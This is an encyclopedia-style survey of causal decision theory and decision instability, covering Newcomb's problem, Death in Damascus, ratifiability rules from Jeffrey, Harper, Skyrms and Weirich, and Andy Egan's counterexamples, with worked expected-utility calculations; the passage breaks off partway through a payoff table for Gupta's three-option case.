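# Andy Egan's counterexamples to causal decision theory, ratifiability and decision instability

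## Causal decision theory and the Death in Damascus problem (1978)

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that a rational act maximizes expected utility, computed from what the agent thinks her acts would cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks an act by how good the news would be that one was going to perform it. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described cases in which CDT seems to recommend an act that the agent expects to turn out badly if she chooses it. Some defenders of CDT reply that these decisions are unstable, meaning that the agent's view of which act is best shifts as she makes up her mind. They argue that Egan's objection relies on an assessment she would already have revised. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had raised the idea of an unstable decision in 1978, in one of the founding papers of CDT,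 with the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus.

### Two ways to compute expected utility

CDT and EDT both start from the agent's credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence in getting that outcome.

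The hard part is deciding which credence to use. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to having fun and passing, and −2 to having fun and failing. Having fun has the higher utility whether she passes or fails, so she concludes that she should not study. She has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. If her credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

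In 1981, David Lewis proposed avoiding the student's mistake by using dependency hypotheses, each of which fully specifies how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what she does. The student might give credence 0.7 to "I pass if I study and fail if I don't", 0.2 to "I pass either way" and 0.1 to "I fail either way". Those credences yield the expected utilities above. What she does now determines which outcome she gets under the true hypothesis, but doesn't affect which hypothesis is true.

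Write Cr for credence, u for utility, A for an act and K for a dependency hypothesis, with the sums running over every K. The two theories are then:

EDT: V(A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(A & K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(A & K)

The formulas differ only in that V uses Cr(K | A), the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she performs A, while U uses Cr(K), her credence in K with no supposition about what she will do. The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, V stands for an act's auspiciousness and U for its efficacy in attaining the agent's goals. Gibbard and Harper computed U from credences in conditionals ("if I were to do A, such-and-such would happen") rather than from Lewis's hypotheses, but the two methods agree on all the cases below.

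For the student, V and U also agree, as long as her decision to study is not evidence about which hypothesis is true. They differ when an act is evidence about something it cannot influence.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

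There are two dependency hypotheses here: the million is in the box whatever she does, or the box is empty whatever she does. Schwarz supposes that the agent is 95% confident in the prediction and that her utility is proportional to money. EDT uses the conditional credences:

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(two boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

CDT needs her unconditional credence that the million is there. Call it p.

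U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing does better than one-boxing by 1,000 for every value of p. Decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better under each dependency hypothesis and so ranks higher however the hypotheses are weighted.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. One-boxers point out that people who took one box almost always left with a million, while people who took two mostly left with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers got rich because of what was in the boxes they were offered. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than those in economy, but not because of the seat they chose. Schwarz also gives an argument about a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well, which I think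 two-boxers find hard to resist.

Such a friend would advise her to take both boxes whether or not the million is there, and the agent knows this without asking.

The same pattern can arise without a superhuman predictor. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In Schwarz's toy version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility whether or not she gets cancer, cancer costs her 10, and her credence in cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. EDT then assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, while CDT rates smoking 1 higher than abstaining whatever she believes about her genes. Evidentialists reply with the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice the desire, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the gene.

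### The man who met Death

In Gibbard and Harper's story, a man runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because the appointment was in Aleppo. Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) traces versions of the tale back to the ninth century.

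Gibbard and Harper added the details that turn the story into a decision problem. Death works from an appointment book, which is drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in. The man knows all this, so being in either city would give him strong evidence that the book names that city.

Let life have utility 1 and death 0, and let the prediction be right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. The two dependency hypotheses are that the book names Aleppo and that it names Damascus. Going to Aleppo saves him only if the book names Damascus, so under CDT the expected utility of Aleppo is his credence that the book names Damascus. Likewise, the expected utility of Damascus is his credence that the book names Aleppo.

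That credence depends on what he expects himself to do. His act probability for an act is his credence, while he deliberates, that he will perform it. Suppose he is inclined to stay in Damascus, with an act probability of 0.2 for Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so Aleppo has an expected utility of 0.74 and Damascus 0.26. This makes him more inclined to go to Aleppo. Once his act probability for Aleppo reaches 0.7, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Damascus now has an expected utility of 0.66 and Aleppo 0.34, so he has reason to favor Damascus again.

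| Act probability of Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This is decision instability, in which growing confidence that one will take an option makes another option look better. The other city's advantage is greatest when he is surest of his choice. EDT avoids this instability because it evaluates each act on the supposition that he performs it. It assigns both cities a value of 0.1 whichever way he leans, so they remain tied.

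Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that Gibbard and Harper themselves called CDT "unstable" in this situation. According to them, Gibbard and Harper also held that whatever the man believes about his own choice, his beliefs will be reflectively inconsistent, because expecting to do one thing gives him a reason to do the other. Gibbard and Harper still argued, in the paper that contains the story, that U is the genuine measure of expected utility.

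Only one row of the table gives him no reason to change his mind, the one with an act probability of 0.5, where the cities tie. Armendt treats this as an equilibrium that sufficiently careful deliberation would reach, and Schwarz likewise suggests in a blog post that the man should be perfectly undecided. The charge of inconsistency therefore holds if he leans toward one city, but is harder to support if he is undecided. However, being undecided gives him no reason to pick either city, and he still has to choose where to be tomorrow.

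Yudkowsky and Soares object that a man who expects to stay in Damascus, and therefore wants to leave, reasons as though Death could predict all of his behaviour except this last decision. A causalist can answer that the man doesn't believe this. Death's appointment book is already written, and he is acting on his present evidence, which suggests that it names Damascus. If his new inclination to leave changes that evidence, he should calculate again. The strength of this answer depends on whether he must calculate again before he acts, and much of the later dispute over Egan's cases depends on the same question.

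### Why Newcomb's problem is stable

In Newcomb's problem, too, the agent's inclinations are evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is 95% reliable, her credence that the opaque box contains the million falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as she moves from certainty that she will one-box to certainty that she will two-box. The expected utility of two-boxing falls from 951,000 to 51,000, and that of one-boxing falls from 950,000 to 50,000. Two-boxing stays ahead by 1,000 throughout, so she never gets a reason to switch. As Armendt observes, her deliberation can converge on high confidence that she will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty.

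In Newcomb's problem, one act dominates because it is best under both hypotheses, so CDT's ranking stays the same whatever the agent's credences. In Death in Damascus, each city is best under one hypothesis, so the ranking depends on which hypothesis the man finds more likely.

A lack of dominance isn't enough to make a decision unstable, though; leaning towards an option must also be evidence against it. If the stranger in the market were a benefactor, waiting with a gift in whichever city he predicted the man would choose, leaning towards Aleppo would make Aleppo look even better, and the man would settle quickly.

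### When travel has a cost

In the symmetric story, CDT's failure to choose hardly seems to matter, because neither city is a better choice than the other. Small changes to the story break this symmetry, so the failure can no longer be excused in that way. One variant, which Armendt credits to Reed Richter (1984), makes staying slightly better than travelling, whichever city is written in Death's book. Another makes the book more reliable about one city than about the other.

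If the journey in the first variant lowers the man's utility by 0.08, then Damascus has an expected utility of 0.10 and Aleppo 0.82 when he is certain that he will stay. When he is certain that he will go, Aleppo has 0.02 and Damascus 0.90. An option is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher expected utility on the supposition that one has decided on it, so neither city is ratifiable. The tie moves only slightly. Both cities now have an expected utility of 0.46 when the probability that he will go to Aleppo is 0.45. The journey would have to lower his utility by 0.8, most of the value of his life, before staying became ratifiable.

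Yet many people who consider such a case think that he should stay, because he will probably die either way and staying at least saves him the ride. EDT also recommends staying, with a value of 0.10 against 0.02 for going. CDT instead favours going if he is fairly sure he will stay, and it is indifferent at the balance point.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, took the intuition seriously while accepting a causal reading of expected utility. In Weirich's version of Death in Damascus, the predictor is certain to be right and the man cannot leave the choice to a coin. Weirich argued that one option is still the rational choice even though it is not ratifiable, because the alternative that would then look better is not ratifiable either. Weirich concluded that a full account of rational choice needs some principle besides maximizing expected utility, but granted that the intuitions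 behind this conclusion were widespread but not uncontroversial. Harper regarded problems in which the agent cannot randomize as pathological, and did not think that a decision rule had to cover them.

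## Ratifiability and deliberation as answers to instability (1981 to 1992)

Ratifiability began as an attempt to repair EDT. Richard Jeffrey had given that theory its best-known form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and he wanted to keep causal notions out of it. Newcomb's problem made this difficult, because he came to think that the act with the best evidential value isn't always the right one. In a 1981 article, and again in the book's second edition in 1983, Jeffrey proposed a further test that would let an evidential theory recommend taking both boxes. Harper then extended the test to CDT and applied it to Death in Damascus. Meanwhile, the philosopher Brian Skyrms was working out what happens when an agent keeps recalculating as her inclinations change.

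### Jeffrey: deciding and performing

Jeffrey's advice was to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Sobel explains in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) that this treats a decision as distinct from the act and prior to it. Someone can decide to take one box and then fail to do it, because of a stroke, for example. A change of mind doesn't count as this kind of failure, because Jeffrey's test concerns the person's final decision.

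To test whether an act is ratifiable, the agent supposes that she has made a final decision to perform it. She then compares the evidential value of performing it with that of doing something else despite her decision. If A* is the decision to do A, then A is ratifiable when V(A | A*) is at least as great as V(B | A*) for every alternative B. Jeffrey's version of ratificationism is the view that the acts worth choosing are the ratifiable ones.

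Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, and that this makes her 95% confident that the million is there. Suppose also that once she knows her decision, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. She then evaluates both acts with the same credence in the million, as in CDT, and two-boxing has an expected value 1,000 higher. One-boxing therefore fails the test. Two-boxing passes, because its expected value is also 1,000 higher if she has decided to take both boxes. If deciding and performing were not distinct, she could not make this comparison, because she can't suppose both that she takes one box and that she takes two.

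The result assumes that performing the act gives no evidence beyond what the decision gives, and Jeffrey's doubts began with this assumption. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which it fails. Two prisoners who think alike must each confess or stay silent. Each gets −4 if both confess and −1 if both stay silent, while a lone confessor gets 0 and the other prisoner −10. Confessing dominates, and under Jeffrey's assumption it is also the only ratifiable act. But van Fraassen supposed that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who has decided to confess then expects −4 if he does confess and −1 if something prevents him, so confessing is unratifiable and staying silent is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, and he conceded in the second edition that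 the rule did not solve every such case.

Sobel doubted that the variant was plausible, because it is hard to think of an accident that would befall one prisoner if and only if it befell the other. But he thought a merely possible counterexample was enough, and he offered another that is less contrived. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message, POPCORN!!!, when and only when there is some left, and that he is highly suggestible. If he decides to stay in his seat and then finds himself walking to the lobby, he has good evidence that the message is working on him and that there is popcorn. Staying is therefore unratifiable. If he decides to go and something stops him, he learns nothing about the popcorn, so going is ratifiable. Yet staying is the sensible choice, because he is nearly sure there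 is no popcorn.

In both cases the verdict depends on the agent's beliefs about slips that she hardly expects to make, and it is hard to see why those beliefs should settle what she ought to do. Skyrms (1990) raised a more basic problem for Jeffrey's purpose in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, arguing that a precise version of the test requires the agent to pick out the facts that her acts cannot influence. That takes causal judgment, and once she has made it, she can compute causal expected utility directly and does not need ratifiability to reach the two-boxer's answer.

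### Harper: maximizing among the ratifiable options

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, had a different use for the idea. In Death in Damascus, the trouble is that CDT gives advice which undermines itself, and a ratifiability test screens out such advice. Harper defined the test with causal expected utility. Write U(B | A) for the expected utility of B computed with the credences that the agent would have on the supposition that she does A:

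U(B | A) = Σ Cr(K | A) × u(B & K)

Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. To evaluate U(B | A), the agent supposes that she does A, which fixes her credences in the dependency hypotheses, and then considers what B would bring about under each of them. She doesn't need to imagine choosing A but doing B by mistake.

Harper's rule is to choose an option with the highest unconditional causal expected utility among the ratifiable ones. It handles Sobel's popcorn case well. Given that the man goes, there is probably popcorn, so going is best. Given that he stays, there is probably none, so staying is best. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, but staying has the higher unconditional utility because he is in fact nearly sure that the popcorn has run out.

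Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, so Harper added mixed acts, which leave the choice to a chance device with fixed probabilities. Suppose the man decides to toss a fair coin between the cities. Harper assumed that Death can predict which mixed act he will use but not how the coin will land. The man then has no more reason to think that the book names Aleppo than that it names Damascus, so his credence in each is 0.5. Given that credence, going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and any mixture of the two all have an expected utility of 0.5. No option is better than the coin toss, so it is ratifiable. If he biased the coin towards Aleppo, and Death could predict this, the book would be more likely to name Aleppo and he would do better to stay in Damascus.

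Harper compared this with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player in such a game sometimes has to randomize to keep an opponent from exploiting her. Game theorists don't consider this a defect of their theory, and Harper saw no reason to treat CDT differently. The coin also gives the man an even chance of survival, while deciding on either city would leave him 90% sure that he was going to die.

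Reed Richter had put forward a harder case. An agent and her partner each choose between two acts, and she expects the partner to choose as she does. If both choose the first act she gets 10, if both choose the second she loses 1,000, and if they differ she gets 100. Richter thought it obvious that she should choose the first act to avoid losing 1,000, although that act isn't ratifiable. Harper replied that she can do better. If she takes the first act with probability 0.9244, and expects her partner to use the same mixture, her expected utility is 16.8. However, this mixture carries a small chance of losing 1,000, and it is attractive only if the partner really is randomizing independently.

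Allowing mixed acts also keeps Harper's rule from giving a bad result in Skyrms's shell game. A predictor puts ten cents under the first of three shells if he predicts that the agent will take it. If he predicts the second, he puts $10 under it and $100 under the third. If he predicts the third, he puts $20 under it and $200 under the second. Only the first shell is ratifiable, because deciding on the second or third makes the other of those two look better. Harper's rule would therefore limit the agent to ten cents if she could only choose a single shell outright. But she can also take the second shell with probability two thirds and the third with probability one third, a mixed act that is ratifiable and has an expected value of about $73.

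### When the agent cannot randomize

Harper's rule therefore relies heavily on the coin. Weirich objected that the world might be deterministic, or that randomizing might carry a heavy penalty. Armendt recalls a version from 1985 in which Death finds out that the man has used a chance device and hunts him down wherever he is. When randomizing is impossible or penalized in these ways, Harper's rule selects no act in Death in Damascus, and it selects the ten cents in the shell game. Weirich thought the rational choice in the shell game was the third shell, which the agent can be confident will pay $20. The shell game is a stronger challenge to the rule than Death in Damascus, because a ratifiable act is available and an unratifiable one still seems better.

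The problems that Harper set aside as pathological arise under fairly ordinary conditions. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proved that a finite problem always has a ratifiable act if the agent can mix her acts freely and two further conditions hold. Randomizing must not itself reduce her utility, and her credences on the supposition that she randomizes must be the corresponding average of her credences on the supposition of each act. Halpern pointed out that people find randomizing mentally taxing, so the first of these two conditions can easily fail.

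For the second, Halpern described a predictor who has a red box and a blue box and puts $1,000 in the one he predicts the agent won't choose. Randomizing evenly between the boxes is ratifiable. But if he also puts the money in the red box whenever he predicts that she will randomize, then planning to randomize gives her a reason to take red, and planning to take red gives her a reason to take blue.

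Weirich also criticized how Harper's rule chooses when several acts are ratifiable. In Skyrms's "nice demon" problem, a reliable predictor rewards the agent if she does what he predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. If the agent is confident just before deciding that she will do the first, that act has the higher causal expected utility at that moment, so Harper's rule recommends it. Weirich objected that those utilities are out of date once she decides, because choosing the second act would give her evidence that she was about to get 2.

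Weirich's own rule has two stages. One option *opposes* another if it looks better supposing the agent chooses the other, and if no series of switches, each to an option that looks at least as good, would lead her back. The agent first discards every opposed option. In Newcomb's problem this removes one-boxing, since two-boxing looks better and no such series leads back to one-boxing. In Death in Damascus each city leads back to the other, so both remain. The agent then ranks the remaining options by how well she expects to do supposing she chooses each. If the journey is a disadvantage, the man should stay in Damascus. The same ranking favours the third shell, at $20, and the nice demon's reward of 2.

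Weirich proved that the rule never eliminates every option in a finite problem. But its second stage is close to the evidential ranking that causalists reject, and Weirich's *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1988) explicitly departs from pure CDT. The main support for this departure is intuition about the cases, and Weirich noted that Ellery Eells had the opposite intuition about a problem much like the shell game.

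### Skyrms: deliberation as a process

Skyrms asked how the agent would get to a decision in the first place. The model that he introduced in 1982 and developed in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats her act probabilities as a state of indecision that changes in rounds. In each round she:

1. computes the causal expected utility of each act;
2. computes the value of the status quo, which is the average of those utilities weighted by her act probabilities;
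3. raises the probability of acts that do better than the status quo;
4. revises her credences about the world to fit her new act probabilities, and starts again.

Skyrms allowed many rules for the third step, provided that they "seek the good". Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, gives the two conditions: the rule may raise an act's probability only if the act beats the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of the acts that do. One rule comes from evolutionary game theory, where types that do better than average become more common:

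new probability = old probability × utility of the act ÷ status quo

Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, points out that the rule requires positive utilities. The 0-to-1 scale for Death in Damascus meets this requirement. Suppose the man starts with a probability of 0.6 that he will go to Aleppo, and the predictor is 90% reliable. His credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.58, so Aleppo has an expected utility of 0.42 and Damascus 0.58. The status quo has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.484. His new probability of going to Aleppo is 0.6 × 0.42 ÷ 0.484, or 0.521. He then repeats the calculation with this new probability.

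| Round | Probability of Aleppo | Expected utility of Aleppo | Expected utility of Damascus | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.499 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.497 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.500 |

Each round removes about four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.5. If he starts at 0.2 instead, the probability rises to 0.416 and then 0.483, approaching 0.5 from below.

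At 0.5 he has reached a deliberational equilibrium, where learning the expected utilities of his acts gives him no reason to revise his credences. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, describes Skyrms's result that such an equilibrium exists whenever the rule seeks the good and credences about the world respond continuously to the deliberation. Rules of this kind share their equilibria but may move at different speeds. Skyrms's other main rule, adapted from the mathematician John Nash, includes an "index of caution". With the index at 10, the man's first step takes him only from 0.6 to 0.594.

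The multiplying rule can never raise a probability from zero, so a man who began certain that he would stay in Damascus would remain certain, however good Aleppo looked.

Skyrms holds that an agent has reason to deliberate because the calculation produces information. If another round would not burden her and she thinks it might change her decision, she would be incoherent to stop. This supports recalculation in an idealized setting, but someone who has to act at once, or who finds thinking burdensome, may have good reason to stop early.

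The model's earliest target was the tickle defence of EDT, as extended by Eells and Jeffrey. They argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires will find that her act gives no further evidence about the prediction, and will therefore take both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) reconstructs Skyrms's reply. Skyrms granted that the link between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes sure what she will do. But while she is undecided, the link is still strong, and evidential reasoning pushes her towards taking one box. Her deliberation stops where the fading link makes the two acts equally good, so she never settles on taking both. Huttegger defends a different model in which an evidentialist does settle on taking both boxes, but he grants that EDT and CDT will still disagree in some other cases.

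The result of causal deliberation can depend on the agent's starting probabilities. If the nice demon never errs, an agent who begins more than two thirds confident that she will do the act worth 1 will become ever more confident of it, and so won't choose the act worth 2. Harper raised a similar worry in 1993 about a two-player game in which the first player has a safe option worth 0.6. Starting from equal probabilities, the first player's deliberation settles on the safe option. Harper argued that if the first player rejected that option, the second player could infer which riskier move a rational opponent had made, and would respond in a way that gave the first player 1. The model therefore needs some account of which starting probabilities are reasonable.

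### An equilibrium of belief is not a coin toss

Harper's coin and Skyrms's equilibrium both involve the number 0.5, but they put the man in different positions. Harper (1986) treated them as the same, suggesting that a man who had reasoned his way to the equilibrium would have become a chance device and would carry out the 50-50 mixed act if forced to choose. On Schwarz's more modest reading, the man is only undecided. *Dicing with death*, a blog post, points out that something other than deliberation must then break the tie.

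If the man tosses a coin that Death cannot predict, he will live with probability 0.5. If he is merely undecided, and Death can predict 90% of the time which city he will end up choosing, he should expect to die with probability 0.9. Each city still has a causal expected utility of 0.5 at the equilibrium, because he thinks each is equally likely to be the one already written in Death's book. A penalty for tossing coins would remove Harper's solution but would not change the equilibrium of belief.

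The two can even differ numerically. Harper considered a man who assigns −100 to death and 0 to survival, and gets an extra 5 for staying in Damascus because he can visit his mother. If he decides by tossing a fair coin, his expected utility is −47.5 whatever Death does. Harper wrote that deliberation would also stop at one half, but with an almost perfect predictor, staying and leaving have equal expected utility when the man's probability of staying is 0.525, so at one half staying is still better.

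Skyrms also did not conclude that a rational agent must always end with a ratifiable act. In the 1990 paper, he noted that a demon might charge for randomizing, detect it, or predict its outcome, and that nobody is entitled to assume that a ratifiable act exists. He wrote that an agent who can see in advance that none exists may as well choose the act with the highest current expected utility and accept the regret she foresees.

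## Egan's cases and his argument against ratifiability rules (from 2007)

Harper and Skyrms treated a decision with no ratifiable act as an awkward case that CDT had to accommodate. Egan used such decisions to argue that CDT is false. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, the draft of his 2007 article, Egan (2005) wrote that cases like the smoking gene had converted him, like other philosophers, to CDT. He still thought that CDT was right about smoking and that EDT was wrong. But he objected that CDT gets the smoking case right by ignoring what an act would reveal about things it can't influence, and that an agent needs this information in other cases. He had no replacement theory.

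### Murder Lesion

Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. She assigns a value of 10 to shooting and hitting him, 0 to not shooting, and −10 to shooting and missing, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts on his life. She has been practising, her gun is accurate, and Alfred is large and slow, so she thinks that if she were to shoot, she would probably hit. But she also knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and more likely to miss when they fire. Most people who shoot have the lesion, and most of them miss.

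Egan requires only that Mary's credence in "if I were to shoot, I would hit" be above 0.5, but below 0.5 on the supposition that she shoots. Suppose her credence is 0.2 given that she shoots and 0.8 given that she doesn't, and she thinks it 10% likely that she will shoot. Her unconditional credence is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. Under CDT, shooting is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 10 = 4.8, so she should shoot. On the supposition that she shoots, however, shooting is worth −6.

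In a footnote, Egan adds that these credences are coherent only if Mary thinks it less than 50% likely that she will shoot. This limit is too strict. If her credence that she would hit is 0.45 given that she shoots and 0.9 given that she doesn't, she can be 60% confident that she will shoot and still have an unconditional credence of 0.63. But there is always some limit on how confident she can be. As she becomes surer that she will shoot, her unconditional credence falls towards the lower figure, and CDT eventually stops recommending that she shoot.

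### The Psychopath Button

Some people told Egan that they did not find it clearly irrational for Mary to shoot. He found almost no such disagreement about a second case, which David Braddon-Mitchell had suggested to him. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would far rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

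To see how CDT handles the case, suppose pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and refraining is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he refrains. He initially thinks he is 1% likely to press, so his unconditional credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059.

| What Paul supposes | Credence that he is a psychopath | Expected utility of pressing | Expected utility of refraining |
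|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.059 | 4.1 | 0 |
| He has decided to press | 0.95 | −85 | 0 |
| He has decided to refrain | 0.05 | 5 | 0 |

CDT uses the first row and recommends pressing. The two options break even when Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, which happens when he thinks he is about 5.6% likely to press. CDT therefore recommends pressing only while Paul is nearly sure that he won't press.

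Egan was not the first to use this structure against CDT. Schwarz also traces it to Richter's 1985 work, and gives a version with money. An agent must open either a white box or a black box. She thinks the white box is equally likely to contain $1,000,000 or $1, so CDT values it at $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain. But if she chooses the white box, she can be almost certain that a predictor has put $1 in it and $1,000 in the black box.

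### What is wrong with pressing?

Egan concluded from these cases that, in general, when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He qualified this in a footnote, because a long shot can be worth taking if the unlikely good outcome is good enough.

He also applied the principle to time travel. Suppose a traveller who cannot change the past wants to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She could steal it before the fire or try to prevent the fire. She is capable and well equipped, so while she is undecided she may be confident that she would succeed if she tried to prevent the fire. But she knows that the fire happened, so she knows that any such attempt will fail. CDT relies on her confidence and can recommend trying to prevent the fire anyway. Egan thought CDT went wrong in the same way in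 cases involving oracles. Someone who learns from an infallible oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated rather than pointlessly poison the neighbours' dogs.

How the principle applies depends on what Paul supposes about his choice. Before he decides, he is 94% confident that pressing would kill the psychopaths and leave him alive. He expects pressing to cause the worse outcome only if he supposes that he will press. If he supposes that he will refrain, he is 95% confident that he is not a psychopath, so he expects refraining to cause the worse outcome. Even allowing for the small risk of death, pressing is then worth 5 and refraining 0. Applied in this way, the principle rules out both options, so Egan needs some further reason to prefer refraining.

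EDT supplies such a reason, because it assigns pressing a value of −85 and refraining a value of 0. But causalists already reject this kind of comparison as a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though people who take one box do much better on average. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued along these lines that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing case against CDT, since they refute the theory only if Newcomb's problem already does.

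The two problems differ, though, because an agent who has decided to take both boxes still thinks that taking both is causally better, whereas Paul, once he decides to press, should judge by CDT's own method that pressing is a disaster. A causalist should take this objection to pressing seriously, although it doesn't yet favour refraining.

### Why neither option is ratifiable

The table shows that if Paul has decided to press, refraining is better, and if he has decided to refrain, pressing is better. Schwarz therefore classifies the Button as an unstable decision problem. More generally, in any two-option case where CDT recommends an unratifiable option, the other option is unratifiable too.

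To see why, let q be Paul's credence that he is a psychopath and s his act probability for pressing. Let q₁ be his credence that he is a psychopath given that he presses, and q₂ the same credence given that he refrains. The unconditional credence is an average of the two conditional ones:

q = s × q₁ + (1 − s) × q₂

CDT recommends pressing, so q is below the break-even point of 0.1. Pressing is unratifiable, so q₁ is above 0.1. Since q is an average of q₁ and q₂, q₂ must be below 0.1, which means that pressing looks better than refraining on the supposition that he refrains.

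The proof assumes that Paul gives some credence to each act. It also assumes, to keep the arithmetic simple, that refraining has a fixed payoff. If the payoff varied, averaging the advantage of pressing over refraining, instead of averaging credences, would lead to the same conclusion.

Egan's case depends on a more important assumption, that deciding to press is as strong evidence of psychopathy as pressing. Suppose many ordinary people decide to press but lose their nerve, while psychopaths go through with it. Paul's credence that he is a psychopath might then be only 0.08 after he decides to press. Given that decision, pressing would be worth 2, and it would be ratifiable.

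### Simple and lexical ratificationism

Egan considered whether a ratifiability rule could rescue CDT. The simplest version, which permits only the best of the ratifiable options, is Harper's rule without the mixed acts. It no longer requires Paul to press, but it doesn't permit him to refrain either. Egan thought a correct theory should endorse refraining, so he rejected the rule as incomplete.

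Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, accepts that a strict rule leads to dilemmas of this kind, but gives another reason to want one. Sometimes an agent's decision to gather free evidence before making a choice is itself a sign of something else. For example, an experimenter may have predicted whether the agent will look inside a box, and arranged a coin in another box based on that prediction. CDT can forbid the agent to look, even though looking is free. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, gathering the evidence is always ratifiable when the only alternative is not to gather it. In such cases, a rule that prohibits only unratifiable acts never forbids gathering it. This gives some support to ratifiability as a constraint, but doesn't resolve Paul's case.

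Egan's second version, lexical ratificationism, always selects an option. It ranks every ratifiable option above every unratifiable one, and ranks the options within each class by their evidential value. Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable, so the rule selects refraining, which has the higher evidential value. In Newcomb's problem and the smoking case, the rule selects the dominant act because it is the only ratifiable one. The rule therefore gives the answer Egan wanted in every case so far.

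However, the lexical rule gives the wrong answer in Sobel's popcorn case. Suppose popcorn has a utility of 5 for the man and the walk to the lobby has a utility of −1. He thinks there is a 90% chance of popcorn given that he goes, because going would suggest that he had seen the subliminal message, and a 5% chance given that he stays. Both acts are ratifiable. Going has an evidential value of 3.5 and staying has 0, so the lexical rule recommends going even if he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn. Harper's rule, which uses causal expected utility at this step, recommends staying if he is nearly sure of that. A two-option case is therefore enough to give a causalist reason to reject the lexical rule's second step.

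### Gupta's three-option case

Egan gave up lexical ratificationism because of a case from the philosopher Anil Gupta. Paul can now smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain. Various lesions affect both what people choose and what is good for them. Cigar smokers would generally be better off with cigarettes, and cigarette smokers would be better off with cigars, but both would be worse off abstaining. People who abstain are generally best off abstaining. The following payoffs are illustrative:

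| Option | Cigar type | Cigarette type | Abstaining type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke cigars | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Smoke cigarettes | 10 | 9 | 0 |
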